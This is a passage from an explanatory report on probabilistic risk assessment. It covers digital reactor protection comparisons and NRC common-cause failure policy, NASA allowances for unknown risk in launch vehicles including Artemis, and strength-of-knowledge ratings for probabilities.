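| Team | Basic events | Core-damaging accidents per million reactor-years | Failed shutdown signals per 100,000 demands | Software's share of protection-system failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF (France) | 64 | 63 | 25 | 66–70% |
| GRS (Germany) | 460 | 67 | 32 | Under 4% |
| KAERI (Korea) | 2,664 | 63 | 24 | 66–70% |
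| NRG (Netherlands) | 5,546 | 78 | 54 | 29% |
| ÚJV (Czechia) | 5,857 | 73 | 45 | 15% |
| VTT (Finland) | 72 | 63 | 24 | 66–70% |

The highest core damage frequency is only 1.24 times the lowest, but the shared pumps and valves account for about 51 accidents in every model. Without them, the teams' figures range from 12 to 27, a factor of 2.25. The teams differ far more on whether software or hardware is the main problem, which an engineer would need to know to improve the system.

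NEA traced the differences to a few choices. The system had 16 identical input modules, which could fail together in so many combinations that ordinary PRA tools can't easily handle them. NRG and ÚJV lumped all combinations of four or more failures into one event, which gave a probability more than ten times as high as the estimates by EDF, KAERI and VTT. GRS assumed that only about 4 percent of software failures would affect all the copies, while most teams assumed that nearly all would. ÚJV divided the given software failure probabilities among several modules instead of applying them to each one.

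After NEA adjusted for these choices, the six core damage frequencies agreed to within 1 percent. The number of basic events made little difference. The agreement is good evidence that the teams could do the same calculation in different ways, but it is little evidence that the answer is right, because the software probabilities were assumptions. When the teams raised either probability to 1 in 1,000 or more, software began to contribute more to core damage than the pumps and valves did.

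The agreement is also not evidence of completeness, because all six teams worked from the same description of the plant. That description left out unwanted signals, manual actions by operators, and interactions between control and protection systems.

The teams also tried assuming no common-cause failures between the two subsystems, which lowered the probability of a failed shutdown signal about a thousandfold. Independence would therefore be very valuable, but different programs do not necessarily fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Leveson had students write 27 versions of a program from one specification and ran each on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

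A more realistic comparison, DIGMORE, adds a second protection system, a hard-wired backup and the controls used in normal operation. Dang and colleagues reported in July 2026 that five organizations had taken part and that the final report was in preparation. *Probabilistic risk assessment of a digital I&C architecture*, a 2025 report from VTT, gives one team's results. Digital systems were not very important to the total risk, partly because of simplifications in the case. The most important digital failures were unwanted signals that stopped the main feedwater, a type of failure that DIGMAP had excluded.

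VTT also found that the beta-factor model, a widely used way of calculating common-cause failures, can be optimistic when two failures are enough to defeat the system. The model assumes that a shared cause disables every copy of a component, so it leaves out causes that disable only two or three. Analysts usually consider this assumption pessimistic.

### What the NRC requires

American policy addresses software failure without relying on a precise probability for it. Under a 1993 policy, the NRC had applicants assume a common-cause failure in the digital system and analyze each accident in the plant's safety report on that basis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means, such as a different kind of system, of performing that function or another that would keep the plant safe. This approach protects against some unknown defects because nobody has to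 identify them first.

The Commission revised the policy in 2023 through the NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076* (2023). The current text, the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, has four points:

1. Applicants must assess the plant's defense in depth and diversity and show that they have identified and addressed vulnerabilities to digital common-cause failures.
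2. They must analyze each postulated failure, using best-estimate methods, a risk-informed approach or both.
3. They must show that each failure is reasonably preventable, that the plant can mitigate it, or that it is not significant to risk. If it is significant and other measures are inadequate, they must provide a diverse means.
4. The main control room must have independent and diverse displays and manual controls for critical safety functions, unless the applicant proposes another approach that is comparably safe.

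The main change lets an applicant avoid adding a diverse system by showing that the risk is small or that other measures are good enough. This could save money on equipment that would hardly improve safety. But if the argument relies on a software failure probability of 1 in 10,000, analysts will have great difficulty establishing that number. It would be safer to set the probability to 1, as in a bounding analysis, and show that the risk is still acceptable.

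In December 2025, the NRC proposed putting part of this into its regulations. The proposed rule, *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), would require designers of safety systems to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function. The 1991 edition of the standard, which the regulations now cite, has no such clause. The proposal treats the standard's detailed methods as guidance and keeps the options the 2023 policy allows.

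A second proposal opened for 30 days of comment on November 20, 2026. An existing rule lets plant owners make certain changes without the NRC's prior approval. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), the agency wants to remove wording that seemed to bar owners from using this rule to modify or replace a reactor protection system with digital equipment. The NRC considers that reading a mistake and says the draft gives owners a clearer path to modern technology. Owners would still have to assess the potential for software common-cause failure, but the guidance for doing so is qualitative. For changes that qualify under the rule, NRC staff would not review the assessment before the new system went into service.

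## Adding an allowance for unknown failures in new launch vehicles

When analysts represent software failure as one event in a fault tree, they usually have to choose its probability by judgment. NASA analysts have tried something similar for whole spacecraft, but they use flight records to estimate how much risk a PRA of a new vehicle typically misses, then add that amount to the result.

Unknown and underappreciated risk is the amount of risk missing from a model's estimate. It comes from scenarios that nobody has recognized and from scenarios that people have recognized but whose probability they greatly underestimated. Both of the Space Shuttle's fatal accidents came from underappreciated scenarios. Before Challenger broke up during launch in 1986, engineers knew that the O-rings sealing its booster joints could fail in the cold. Before Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in 2003,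 they knew that foam from the external fuel tank could damage the orbiter. The allowance therefore covers both completeness uncertainty and bad estimates for scenarios already identified.

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett make the main case for an allowance in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. They point out that space projects routinely hold reserves of money, time and mass, but managers compare a PRA result directly with the highest risk they will accept. That comparison is reasonable only if the PRA has missed very little. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created to advise NASA, had made the same complaint in its report for 2014. It warned that the real risk of the Space Launch System (SLS) rocket and the Orion capsule could be much higher than calculated, especially on early flights, and asked for "a healthy margin"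 between the calculated figure and the limit.

### The Shuttle in hindsight

Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle crew on one flight varied widely. In 1982, a contractor relied on engineering judgment and put the chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, another contractor made more use of failure data and got about 1 in 35. NASA's first in-house PRA, in 1995, covered only part of the vehicle and gave 1 in 131. After the Columbia accident, full-scope PRAs gave between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90.

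In 2011, NASA analysts applied the latest of these PRAs to earlier flights, changing the model to match the vehicle as it was at each launch. They estimated the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues then estimated what a detailed PRA would have shown if the two accidents had not happened. For debris strikes and catastrophic booster failures, they replaced the hindsight probabilities for early flights with the lower ones that analysts assigned decades later to the improved vehicle. The total risk was about 5 times the reduced figure just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, and about 3 times the reduced figure before the 87th flight, in 1997.

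The redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40 percent. But in the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, more debris hit the orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80 percent. If the known risk stayed the same, that increase alone would have pushed the factor from 3 back above 5.

The flight record can't confirm these factors. The chance that the first loss would come on exactly the 25th flight is about 1 percent whether the risk on every flight was 1 in 12 or five times lower, at 1 in 60. The factor of 5 therefore depends on the PRA model and on a judgment about what analysts would have believed in 1986. It may also be too low, because both figures leave out any danger that NASA never discovered.

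### Failures on early flights

Launch vehicles usually become more reliable as engineers find and fix defects, a process called reliability growth. Benjamin and colleagues looked at 19 families of launch vehicles that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of them had flown at least five times by the end of 1999, and 28 percent of their first five launches failed (21 of 75). About 7 percent of all launches across the 19 families failed.

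That fourfold difference isn't the allowance itself, because known risks also fall as a vehicle matures. Benjamin and colleagues tried to separate the two effects for three vehicles:

| Launch vehicle | Total risk at first ÷ known risk at first | Known risk at first ÷ mature risk |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya/Soyuz (Soviet Union) | 10 | 2.0 |
| Atlas (US) | 3 | 1.6 |
| Delta (US) | 1 | 1.7 |

They explain the first column by how each vehicle was developed. Soviet engineers developed Molniya/Soyuz in an extreme hurry early in the Cold War, and the developers of Atlas were under somewhat less pressure. Delta's engineers started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in 5 of its 10 launches in its first year, so many of the design's flaws were already known.

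The explanation is plausible, but most of the early launch programs never had a PRA, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known risk from the same flight records they were trying to explain.

They also fitted a curve to the period when unknown and underappreciated risk dominated. For all three vehicles and the Shuttle, the total risk fell at about the same rate:

risk after n flights = initial risk × e^(−0.018n)

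At this rate, the risk halves after ln 2 ÷ 0.018, or about 39 flights. That would take nine months for an uncrewed rocket that launches every week, but about 39 years for a crewed moon rocket that flies once a year.

### The margin ratios

Benjamin and colleagues turned these results into a table for analysts whose vehicle hasn't flown yet. The margin ratio is the unknown and underappreciated risk divided by the known risk, so:

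total risk = known risk × (1 + margin ratio)

In the version below, "unfamiliar design" means new technology, existing technology combined in a new way, a design scaled up or down beyond engineers' experience, or tight coupling between parts. The last column applies each ratio to a PRA result of 1 in 500.

| Margin ratio | Conditions | Example | 1 in 500 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, and signs that the risk has leveled off | All four vehicles after 125 flights | 1 in 500 |
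| About 1 | Mild time pressure at most; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management; familiar design | Delta, first 75 flights | 1 in 250 |
| About 2 | At least moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least level with safety; fairly hierarchical management; familiar design | Atlas, first 75 flights | 1 in 167 |
| About 2 | Significant time pressure and an unfamiliar design, but safety ahead of cost and schedule, and inclusive management | The Shuttle's first 75 flights, if it had had the post-Columbia improvements | 1 in 167 |
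| About 4 | Significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least level with safety; fairly hierarchical management; unfamiliar design | The Shuttle as it was, first 75 flights | 1 in 100 |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; very hierarchical management; design well beyond experience | Molniya/Soyuz, first 75 flights | 1 in 50 |

(In the third row, the original has a design that "does involve" new technology. The wording around it suggests that a "not" has dropped out, although Atlas was a new design.)

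If a new crewed vehicle meets the conditions for a ratio of 4 and its PRA gives a 1 in 500 (0.002) chance of losing the crew, the allowance is 4 × 0.002 = 0.008 and the total risk is 0.01, or 1 in 100. The PRA has captured a fifth of that total, so risk coverage, C, is 0.2 if the risk it misses in underappreciated scenarios counts as unmodeled. Managers can also work backward from the highest total risk they will accept on the first flight. If that limit is 1 in 100, the PRA estimate has to be 1 in 500 or lower.

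The ratios apply only to a full-scope PRA whose results are consistent with those for similar vehicles that have flown many times. An analyst who has knowingly left out fires or debris can't use them to account for those risks.

Few cases support the table, and each ratio above zero comes mainly from one vehicle. Time pressure, management and design all vary together, so four vehicles aren't enough to tell which factor matters most. The table also gives Delta a ratio of 1, although its total risk was about equal to its known risk, which implies a ratio of 0.

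Benjamin and colleagues cite nuclear power as further support. They count three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years through the end of 2012. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, about 4 times the rate estimated in the Reactor Safety Study. Counting the three melted cores at Fukushima separately would raise the ratio to more than 6. But the study's estimate was for American reactors. Only one of the accidents happened at an American plant, and Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design.

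The choice of ratio also depends on a judgment about the organization that built the vehicle. Suppose the limit is 1 in 150 and the vehicle has an unfamiliar design and a tight schedule. If its managers put safety first and listen to their staff, the ratio is 2 and the estimated risk is 1 in 167, which meets the limit. If they don't, the ratio is 4 and the risk is 1 in 100, which exceeds it. Few managers will admit to falling short in these ways, so somebody outside the program should choose the ratio.

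### Whether unknown risk scales with known risk

Analysts who multiply the PRA result assume that a vehicle with twice the known risk also has twice the unknown risk. Benjamin and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to what engineers do after accidents. After Columbia, crews photographed the orbiter's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also show damage from micrometeoroids. Measures like this reduce several risks at once, including some that nobody has thought of. They concede that a fix aimed narrowly at one scenario would not reduce these other risks.

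Treating unknown risk as a fixed multiple of the PRA result or as a fixed amount can make a large difference. Suppose engineers duplicate one valve and this cuts the PRA result from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. If unknown risk is set at 4 times the PRA result, the total falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, as if the second valve had also removed half of the unknown risk. If the unknown risk stays at 0.008, the total is 0.009, or 1 in 111.

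Multiplying also makes a vehicle look riskier when analysts find more of its failure scenarios. Suppose they discover a scenario with a probability of 0.001 that had been part of the unknown risk. The vehicle is as dangerous as before, but the PRA result rises to 0.003, and multiplying it by 5 gives 0.015, or 1 in 67. To keep the total at 1 in 100, the analysts would have to lower the ratio to about 2.3, and the table has no condition that allows this.

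The launch data are also somewhat at odds with strict scaling. In Benjamin and colleagues' fitted curves, known risk fell nearly seven times as fast per flight for the Shuttle as for Molniya/Soyuz, but total risk fell at about the same rate for both during the period when unknown and underappreciated risk dominated. A ratio is still a sensible starting point before the first flight, because hurried or careless work probably adds to both kinds of risk. It is much less suitable for estimating how much a particular design change has helped.

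A vehicle may never become as safe as its PRA indicates. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, call the idea that it eventually will "a hope, rather than an insight". Some unknown failure modes may be impossible to remove, and any modification can introduce new ones, as the change of foam did. In their view, a PRA gives a rough upper bound on how reliable the mature vehicle will be. The ratio of 0 after 125 flights is therefore optimistic, and Columbia broke up as late as the Shuttle's 113th flight.

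### A branch for unknown causes

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, put the allowance inside the fault tree. Next to the modeled causes of a system's failure, they add a branch for unknown causes, and the system fails if either branch does. Let PK be the probability of failure from known causes, PU from unknown causes, and PT from any cause. If the known and unknown causes are independent:

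PT = PK + PU − PK × PU

The last term avoids double-counting the cases in which both happen. Rearranging gives:

PU = (PT − PK) ÷ (1 − PK)

PK comes from the PRA, but PT does not. For PT, Everett and Dezfuli use the analysts' overall belief about how often a system of this type fails. For instance, the failure rates of launch vehicles have historically fallen no lower than around 1 in 200, so it would be reasonable to doubt that a new vehicle's rate will be below 1 in 500.

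In Everett and Dezfuli's example, PK is 0.1 and PT is 0.3 on average, so the formula gives a PU of 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. They use a probability distribution for each quantity instead of a single number, and their simulation gives a mean PU of 0.23.

That result depends on assuming that the two uncertainties are totally correlated, meaning that if the known risk is at the high end of its range, the unknown risk is too. This makes sense if the main uncertainty is how well the organization does its work. It makes less sense if the unknown causes are unrelated to the known ones, which is the paper's justification for the independence in the formula. The paper leaves the general case, with partial correlation, unsolved.

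This method handles a newly discovered scenario better than a multiplier does. If the analysts find a scenario that raises PK from 0.1 to 0.15 and have no reason to change PT, PU falls from 0.22 to about 0.18. They can also add an unknown-causes branch to each subsystem, which may show that the most worrying part of a vehicle is a new one with few known problems. Successful flights can lower PU, whereas they hardly affect an ordinary PRA. Everett and Dezfuli describe an ordinary PRA as the special case in which the analyst is certain that the list of causes is complete.

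The weakness of PU is that it is only the difference between a calculation and a belief. If the analysts had believed the total was 0.15 instead of 0.3, PU would have been about three quarters smaller, at 0.06 instead of 0.22. They cannot use the fault tree to tell which total is right.

Everett and Dezfuli do revise the belief in light of the PRA, using a completeness factor, PK ÷ PT, which is the same as C. In their example, this factor has a mean of 0.3. A PRA result of 0.1 then suggests a total of about 0.33, which mostly confirms their starting estimate of 0.3. But the mean of the completeness factor is also a judgment. Their update also treats the PRA's distribution as 100 separate pieces of evidence, although there is only one PRA, which makes the result look more certain than it should.

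### Estimates from first flights

Analysts can also start from the flight record and ignore the PRA at first. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) collected data on the first two flights of new vehicles since 1980 from developers that already had at least five successful launches. Fifteen of the 151 flights failed, or about 1 in 10.

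They then estimated the risk for a hypothetical new rocket from the record of each kind of part. For example, upper-stage engines failed 3 times in 148 uses on these flights, or 0.0203 per engine. The hypothetical rocket has two, so the chance that at least one fails is:

1 − (1 − 0.0203)² = 0.040

Doing the same for the other engines, solid boosters, steering, electronics, and stage and fairing separation gives a 0.134 chance that something fails, or about 1 in 7.5. This is worse than the average of 1 in 10 because the rocket has more parts than most.

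Cross and Vesely let analysts reduce the estimate for parts with a good record. Credit equivalent to five flights for the boosters, the upper-stage engines and some of the steering brings the total down to about 0.09. To combine an early-flight estimate with a PRA, they take a weighted average:

p = (1 − f) × PRA estimate + f × early-flight estimate

The weight f is 1 for an untried design and falls to 0 for a mature one. The combined estimate is 0.068, or about 1 in 15, when the PRA result is 0.002 (1 in 500), the early-flight estimate is 0.134 and f is 0.5.

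That is far worse than the 1 in 100 from a margin ratio of 4. Part of the difference is that Cross and Vesely estimate the chance of losing the mission, and a crew can survive a failed launch if the escape system works. Still, if the escape system saved the crew nine times out of ten, a launch risk of 0.134 would leave a 1 in 75 chance of losing them, before counting anything that could go wrong later in the flight. A PRA result of 1 in 500 for the rocket alone would also be better than any launch vehicle has achieved, so it fails the condition that known risk should match experience with similar vehicles.

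The two methods differ even more in how fast the risk falls. Cross and Vesely's estimate drops from 1 in 7 to 1 in 14 after one successful flight and to 1 in 75 after ten. On Benjamin and colleagues' curve, ten flights reduce the risk by only about a sixth. The curves aren't fully comparable, because Cross and Vesely assume that every flight succeeds, while the older records include failures. But halving the risk after one success is hard to reconcile with Cross and Vesely's own data. They combined first and second flights because the two had similar failure rates.

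### Which flights to count

Any estimate from history depends on which vehicles the analyst treats as similar. Benjamin and colleagues found a first-launch failure rate of 26 percent across 19 rocket families. Cross and Vesely's rate is lower, at 10 percent, partly because they leave out inexperienced developers and partly because they count an old rocket with a new upper stage as a new vehicle. Both choices are defensible for a rocket from an established company that reuses old engines, but they would make the estimate too low for a company's first rocket.

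The problem persists after a vehicle has flown many times. *Quantitative Launch and Space Transport Vehicle Reliability and Safety Requirements* (Guarro, 2014) gives the example of Titan IV, an American rocket that failed on 4 of its 39 flights. There were two main versions. The first version's main body failed twice in 22 flights. The second's never failed in 17, although faulty upper stages caused the loss of two of those missions. Someone estimating the risk of a main-body failure on the next flight could have used 0 in 17 or 2 in 39, depending on how different they thought the two versions were.

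Published predictions put the chance of failure for Titan IV without its upper stage at 1 in 400. The actual rate, 2 in 39, was about 20 times higher. The predictions came from a narrower method than a full PRA, so this comparison does not establish a margin ratio of 19. They included random part failures but not mistakes in design or assembly. In Guarro's review of American launches from 1957 to early 2011, random part failures caused none of the known launch failures.

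### Artemis

NASA's Artemis program to return astronauts to the Moon uses the SLS rocket and Orion capsule that the safety panel warned about in its report for 2014. Wattles reports in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* that NASA put the chance of losing Orion at 1 in 125 before the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022. Officials declined to give a number before Artemis II, which was to take four astronauts around the Moon.

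At a briefing on March 12, 2026, John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that new rockets had historically succeeded on their first flight about half the time. He said a program that launches regularly might expect a failure rate of 1 in 50 by its second or third flight. He placed Artemis II between the two because more than three years had passed since Artemis I. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026) also quotes him as saying of NASA's calculated probabilities, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean". The calculations ranked micrometeoroids and orbital debris as the biggest risk, but he noted that the last two disasters had begun during launch.

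Honeycutt's doubts are reasonable and are much the same as the reasons for adding an allowance. But a range from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2 is too wide to help anyone decide whether to fly. NASA could have published its calculated figure along with an estimate based on early flights and explained why the two differed.

Orion's heat shield came back from the uncrewed Artemis I flight with unexpected cracks and divots. NASA spent more than a year finding out why, then changed the capsule's path back to Earth for Artemis II. That mission flew in April 2026 and brought its crew home safely, and NASA (2026) confirmed in October that the heat shield had performed as expected. The uncrewed flight exposed the problem while no lives were at stake, which no calculated allowance for unknown failures could have done.

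Two successful flights alone provide little evidence about the rocket's failure rate. The simplest Bayesian estimate of the success rate in Guarro's paper, which initially treats every rate as equally likely, is (successes + 1) ÷ (flights + 2). After two successes in two flights, it gives a 1 in 4 chance of failure on the next flight. Cross and Vesely's figures for their hypothetical rocket give 1 in 21.

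For the first Moon landings, NASA has limited the risk of losing the crew to 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*. These are limits, not estimates of the risk. If the limit of 1 in 30 has to cover unknown and underappreciated risk, and the margin ratio is 4, the PRA must show a risk of 1 in 150 or lower. A ratio of 4 or more seems appropriate for a lander that depends on refueling in orbit on a scale that nobody has tried. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* reports gaps in the testing of the landers and in the analysis of whether crews could survive an accident.

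The safety panel has pressed NASA to reduce the unknown risk directly. It asked NASA in recommendation 2025-05-02 to reexamine the plan for Artemis III, then planned as the first landing, and to consider spreading its many "firsts" over several missions, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. On February 27, 2026, NASA announced that Artemis III would stay in Earth orbit and practice docking with one or both landers in 2027. Uncrewed landers are to attempt the descent to the Moon before astronauts do.

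## Reporting how strong the knowledge behind a probability is

A margin ratio of 4 for a new launch vehicle is based mainly on one earlier vehicle, while the failure rate of a common pump may be based on thousands of tests. Once both numbers are in a model, readers can't tell from the result which one has less evidence behind it. Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, and several colleagues want analysts to report a strength-of-knowledge rating with each probability. The rating is a judgment of how well data, understanding and agreement support the probability.

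### Equal probabilities, unequal knowledge

The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a guide written with Aven's help, illustrates the problem with two coins. The first is ordinary, and long experience with such coins supports a probability of 0.5 for heads. The second may be abnormal, and you aren't allowed to look at it. Most people would say 0.5 again, but only because they have no reason to favor either side.

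In Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition of risk, each scenario has a true frequency that the analyst doesn't know. Flage and Aven, in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* (2009), recommend avoiding this idea. For them, a probability is the analyst's degree of belief in an event A, given background knowledge K:

P(A | K)

The background knowledge K includes the data, models, expert opinions and assumptions behind the probability. On this view, the probability isn't uncertain, because there is no true value it could differ from. But K may be wrong. Until about 1960, for example, engineers believed that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments seemed to confirm this, but the experimenters had used too little gas.

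Aven and colleagues therefore include the knowledge in the description of risk. One form, from the Society for Risk Analysis's 2015 glossary, is:

(C′, Q, K)

C′ is the set of events and consequences that the analysts have specified. Q is a measure of uncertainty about them, usually a probability but sometimes an interval. K is the supporting knowledge, including a judgment of its strength, and is the main addition to Kaplan and Garrick's triplets.

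### Criteria for weak and strong knowledge

Flage and Aven proposed four criteria for rating uncertainty as minor, moderate or significant. Later papers restated these ratings as strong, moderate and weak knowledge.

| | Strong if all of these hold | Weak if any of these holds |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and models | The phenomena are well understood and the models predict accurately enough | The phenomena are poorly understood, or the models are missing or predict badly |
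| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications |
| Data | Plentiful and reliable | Missing or unreliable |
| Experts | Broad agreement | Disagreement |

Anything in between is moderate. The estimate for extreme solar flares that Fiely and colleagues used in screening would be weak on data alone, since the 400 years of records contained no such flare.

Flage and Aven also ask how much each weak point matters. An assumption deserves attention if a small change in it would alter the decision, but it can probably stay if only an unrealistic change would do so. The answer can depend on what the analysis is for. For example, analysts may have only a crude model of how leaking gas spreads across an oil platform. If leaks are very rare, errors in that model may hardly affect the yearly risk, but they could greatly affect the estimate of how many people would die after a leak, which someone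 designing escape routes needs.

### Two tanks with the same estimate

Companies often accept a risk if its estimated probability is below a fixed limit. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association proposes a rule that also takes account of knowledge:

| Estimated probability | Strong knowledge | Moderate knowledge | Weak knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the limit | Accept | Accept | Give the probability little weight |
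| Below the limit by a moderate or narrow margin | Accept | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk |
| Above the limit | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk |

Suppose that a company's limit for a serious leak from a storage tank is 2 in 10,000 per year. Its analysts estimate 1 in 10,000 for each of two tanks. (The tanks and their numbers are fictional.)

The first is a propane tank of a standard design. Such tanks have had 20 serious leaks in 200,000 tank-years, and the 90 percent range for the rate is about 0.7 to 1.5 leaks per 10,000 tank-years. Engineers understand how the tanks corrode, specialists agree on the figure, and the main assumption is that inspections will continue as before. The company accepts the tank because this knowledge is strong.

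The second is a new kind of hydrogen tank with no service record. It leaks seriously only if both of its seals fail in the same year. The analysts give each seal a 1 in 100 chance of failing and multiply:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Specialists disagree about how the seals age, and nobody has tested whether one seal's failure makes the other more likely to fail. The knowledge is weak, so the company has to reduce the risk before it uses the tank.

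### Asking what happens if an assumption fails

A rating of "weak" tells the company little about what to fix. In 2013, Aven proposed a more specific method, called assumption-deviation analysis. The analysts list their assumptions, then judge how likely each one is to fail, what would follow, and how well they can support those judgments. For the hydrogen tank, the result might be:

| Assumption | Chance that it fails | Yearly leak probability if it fails | Support for these judgments |
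|---|---|---|---|
| The seals fail independently | 10% | 50 in 10,000 | Weak: no tests of the two seals together |
| Staff replace the seals on schedule | 20% | 1.5 in 10,000 | Strong: records from similar sites |
| The site never gets colder than −20 °C | 1% | 9 in 10,000 | Strong: 80 years of weather records |

The figure of 50 in 10,000 assumes that when one seal fails, a shared cause such as brittleness gives the other a 50% chance of failing too (0.01 × 0.5). Late replacement is twice as likely as a shared cause, but it would leave the risk below the limit, so the company should spend its testing budget on the seals.

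In *Knowledge in Risk Assessment and Management*, edited by Aven and Zio (2018), Flage and Berner use the same three judgments to quickly screen for assumptions that deserve a fuller analysis. One of their oil platform examples is the assumption that exactly 50 people will always be on board. Analysts know the number will vary, but fixing it saves work.

Some assumptions also need watching after the analysis is finished. In *Managing assumptions in climate risk assessments using assumption-based planning*, Eisinger, Hafver and colleagues (2025) applied a planning method that James Dewar described in 2002. In this method, a signpost is a sign that an assumption is becoming less reliable, such as wear on both hydrogen seals at one inspection. A shaping action helps keep the assumption true, such as making the seals from different materials. A hedging action limits the harm if the assumption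 fails anyway, such as moving offices away from the tank.

They tried this on a published study of flood risk in Bergen, Norway, and found 23 assumptions. They rated the risk from ten of them low, seven medium and six high. One of the six was that a once-in-a-century storm drops 60 millimeters of rain in an hour, of which the sewers carry away 20. Their signpost for this assumption is a continuing comparison of actual rainfall and sewer capacity with those figures. Nuclear PRAs have similar assumptions that can stop being true, such as that tornado barriers are in place, since a maintenance crew may have to move them.

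### Black swans

Aven uses "black swan" for an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge and beliefs. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, distinguishes three types, which relate to completeness uncertainty in different ways:

| Type | Who knew about it | Is it completeness uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown unknown | Nobody | Yes. It is an unknown omission. |
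| Unknown known | Other people, but not the analysts | Yes. The analysts can't list it, but they could learn of it by asking the right person. |
| Event judged negligible | The analysts, who didn't believe it would happen | Only if they left it out. If they included it with far too low a probability, the list is complete but the number is wrong. |

The last type resembles the "underappreciated" part of NASA's unknown and underappreciated risk.

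Haugen and Vinnem (2015) want to reserve the term "black swan" for unknown unknowns, because they think the wider definition leads to bad risk management. They have a point. If another department knew about the danger, the company needed a better search, and calling the event a black swan makes the failure sound excusable. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association keeps the wider definition but rejects "unthinkable" as a reason for doing nothing.

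Real accidents can be hard to sort into these types. Before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, any analyst of offshore drilling would have listed a blowout, but the combination of failures was a surprise. People misjudged a pressure test and missed signs of fluid entering the well, equipment failed to divert the gas, and the valve meant to cut and seal the well did not seal it.

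Surprise also depends on how many installations someone is responsible for. An accident with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 would astonish the crew of one platform. Across 100 such platforms, the yearly probability of at least one such accident is about 1 in 100, so a regulator responsible for all of them should be less surprised.

### Whether completeness uncertainty is a separate problem

In another chapter of Aven and Zio's book, Bjerga, Aven and Flage call "completeness uncertainty" an obsolete term. Their example is a hamlet of 50 people on a Norwegian fjord, where a rockslide could cause a deadly wave. Their simple model predicts 2 deaths if the warning system works and 40 if it doesn't. Suppose the warning works and 2 villagers die, but the wave also kills 10 people on a fishing boat that the model left out. The model's prediction is then too low by 10 deaths. They therefore treat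 an omission as one more cause of model error, and complete the list of scenarios by adding Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category.

This is tidy, but analysts can't test a contributor they haven't named by running the model with and without it. The separate term is worth keeping because the remedies differ.

Their practical advice is more useful. They suggest starting the event tree with "a wave" instead of "a rockslide", which includes undersea landslides and any other cause of a similar wave. Analysts must then estimate how often such waves occur from all causes, but no longer need a separate branch for each cause.

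They also object to dropping contributors based on probability alone, as the NRC's screening tests largely allow. They would keep the fishing boats in the model even if boats entered the fjord only one day a year, because leaving them out could make the predicted death toll badly wrong and adding them is easy. In a large PRA, adding every such item would be a lot of work, so analysts still need the NRC's limits. A sensible compromise would be to require stronger knowledge behind an estimate when analysts use it to remove a contributor.

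### The Bayesian reply

Some analysts see no need for a separate rating because they think the probability should reflect all uncertainty, including doubt about the model. Leading defenders of this Bayesian approach include George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer who later became an NRC commissioner, and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford University.

Bayesians can already express the difference in knowledge about the two coins through the probabilities they assign to sequences of tosses. For the ordinary coin, the probability of two heads in a row is 1 in 4. For the hidden coin, suppose that every possible bias is equally likely. The probability of heads on the first toss is still 1 in 2, but a head makes it more likely that the coin favors heads, so the probability of a second head rises to 2 in 3. The probability of two heads in a row is therefore 1 in 3.

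The same reasoning applies to the hydrogen tank. A Bayesian would say that 1 in 10,000 was never the probability of a leak. It was the probability of a leak *if the seals fail independently*. The analysts gave that assumption a 10 percent chance of being wrong, so the probability should have been:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00059

That is about 6 in 10,000, three times the limit, so the company rejects the tank without needing a separate rating of the knowledge behind the figure. It can also compare the figure with the cost of better seals, which it couldn't do with a rating of "weak".

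Aven and colleagues can answer that the 10 percent is poorly supported. If the analysts had said 1 percent, the result would have been about 1.5 in 10,000, and the tank would have passed. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) question whether probabilities can properly reflect what analysts know about rare catastrophes. Eisinger and colleagues raise the practical objection that assigning a probability to every assumption soon becomes infeasible and tends to introduce further assumptions.

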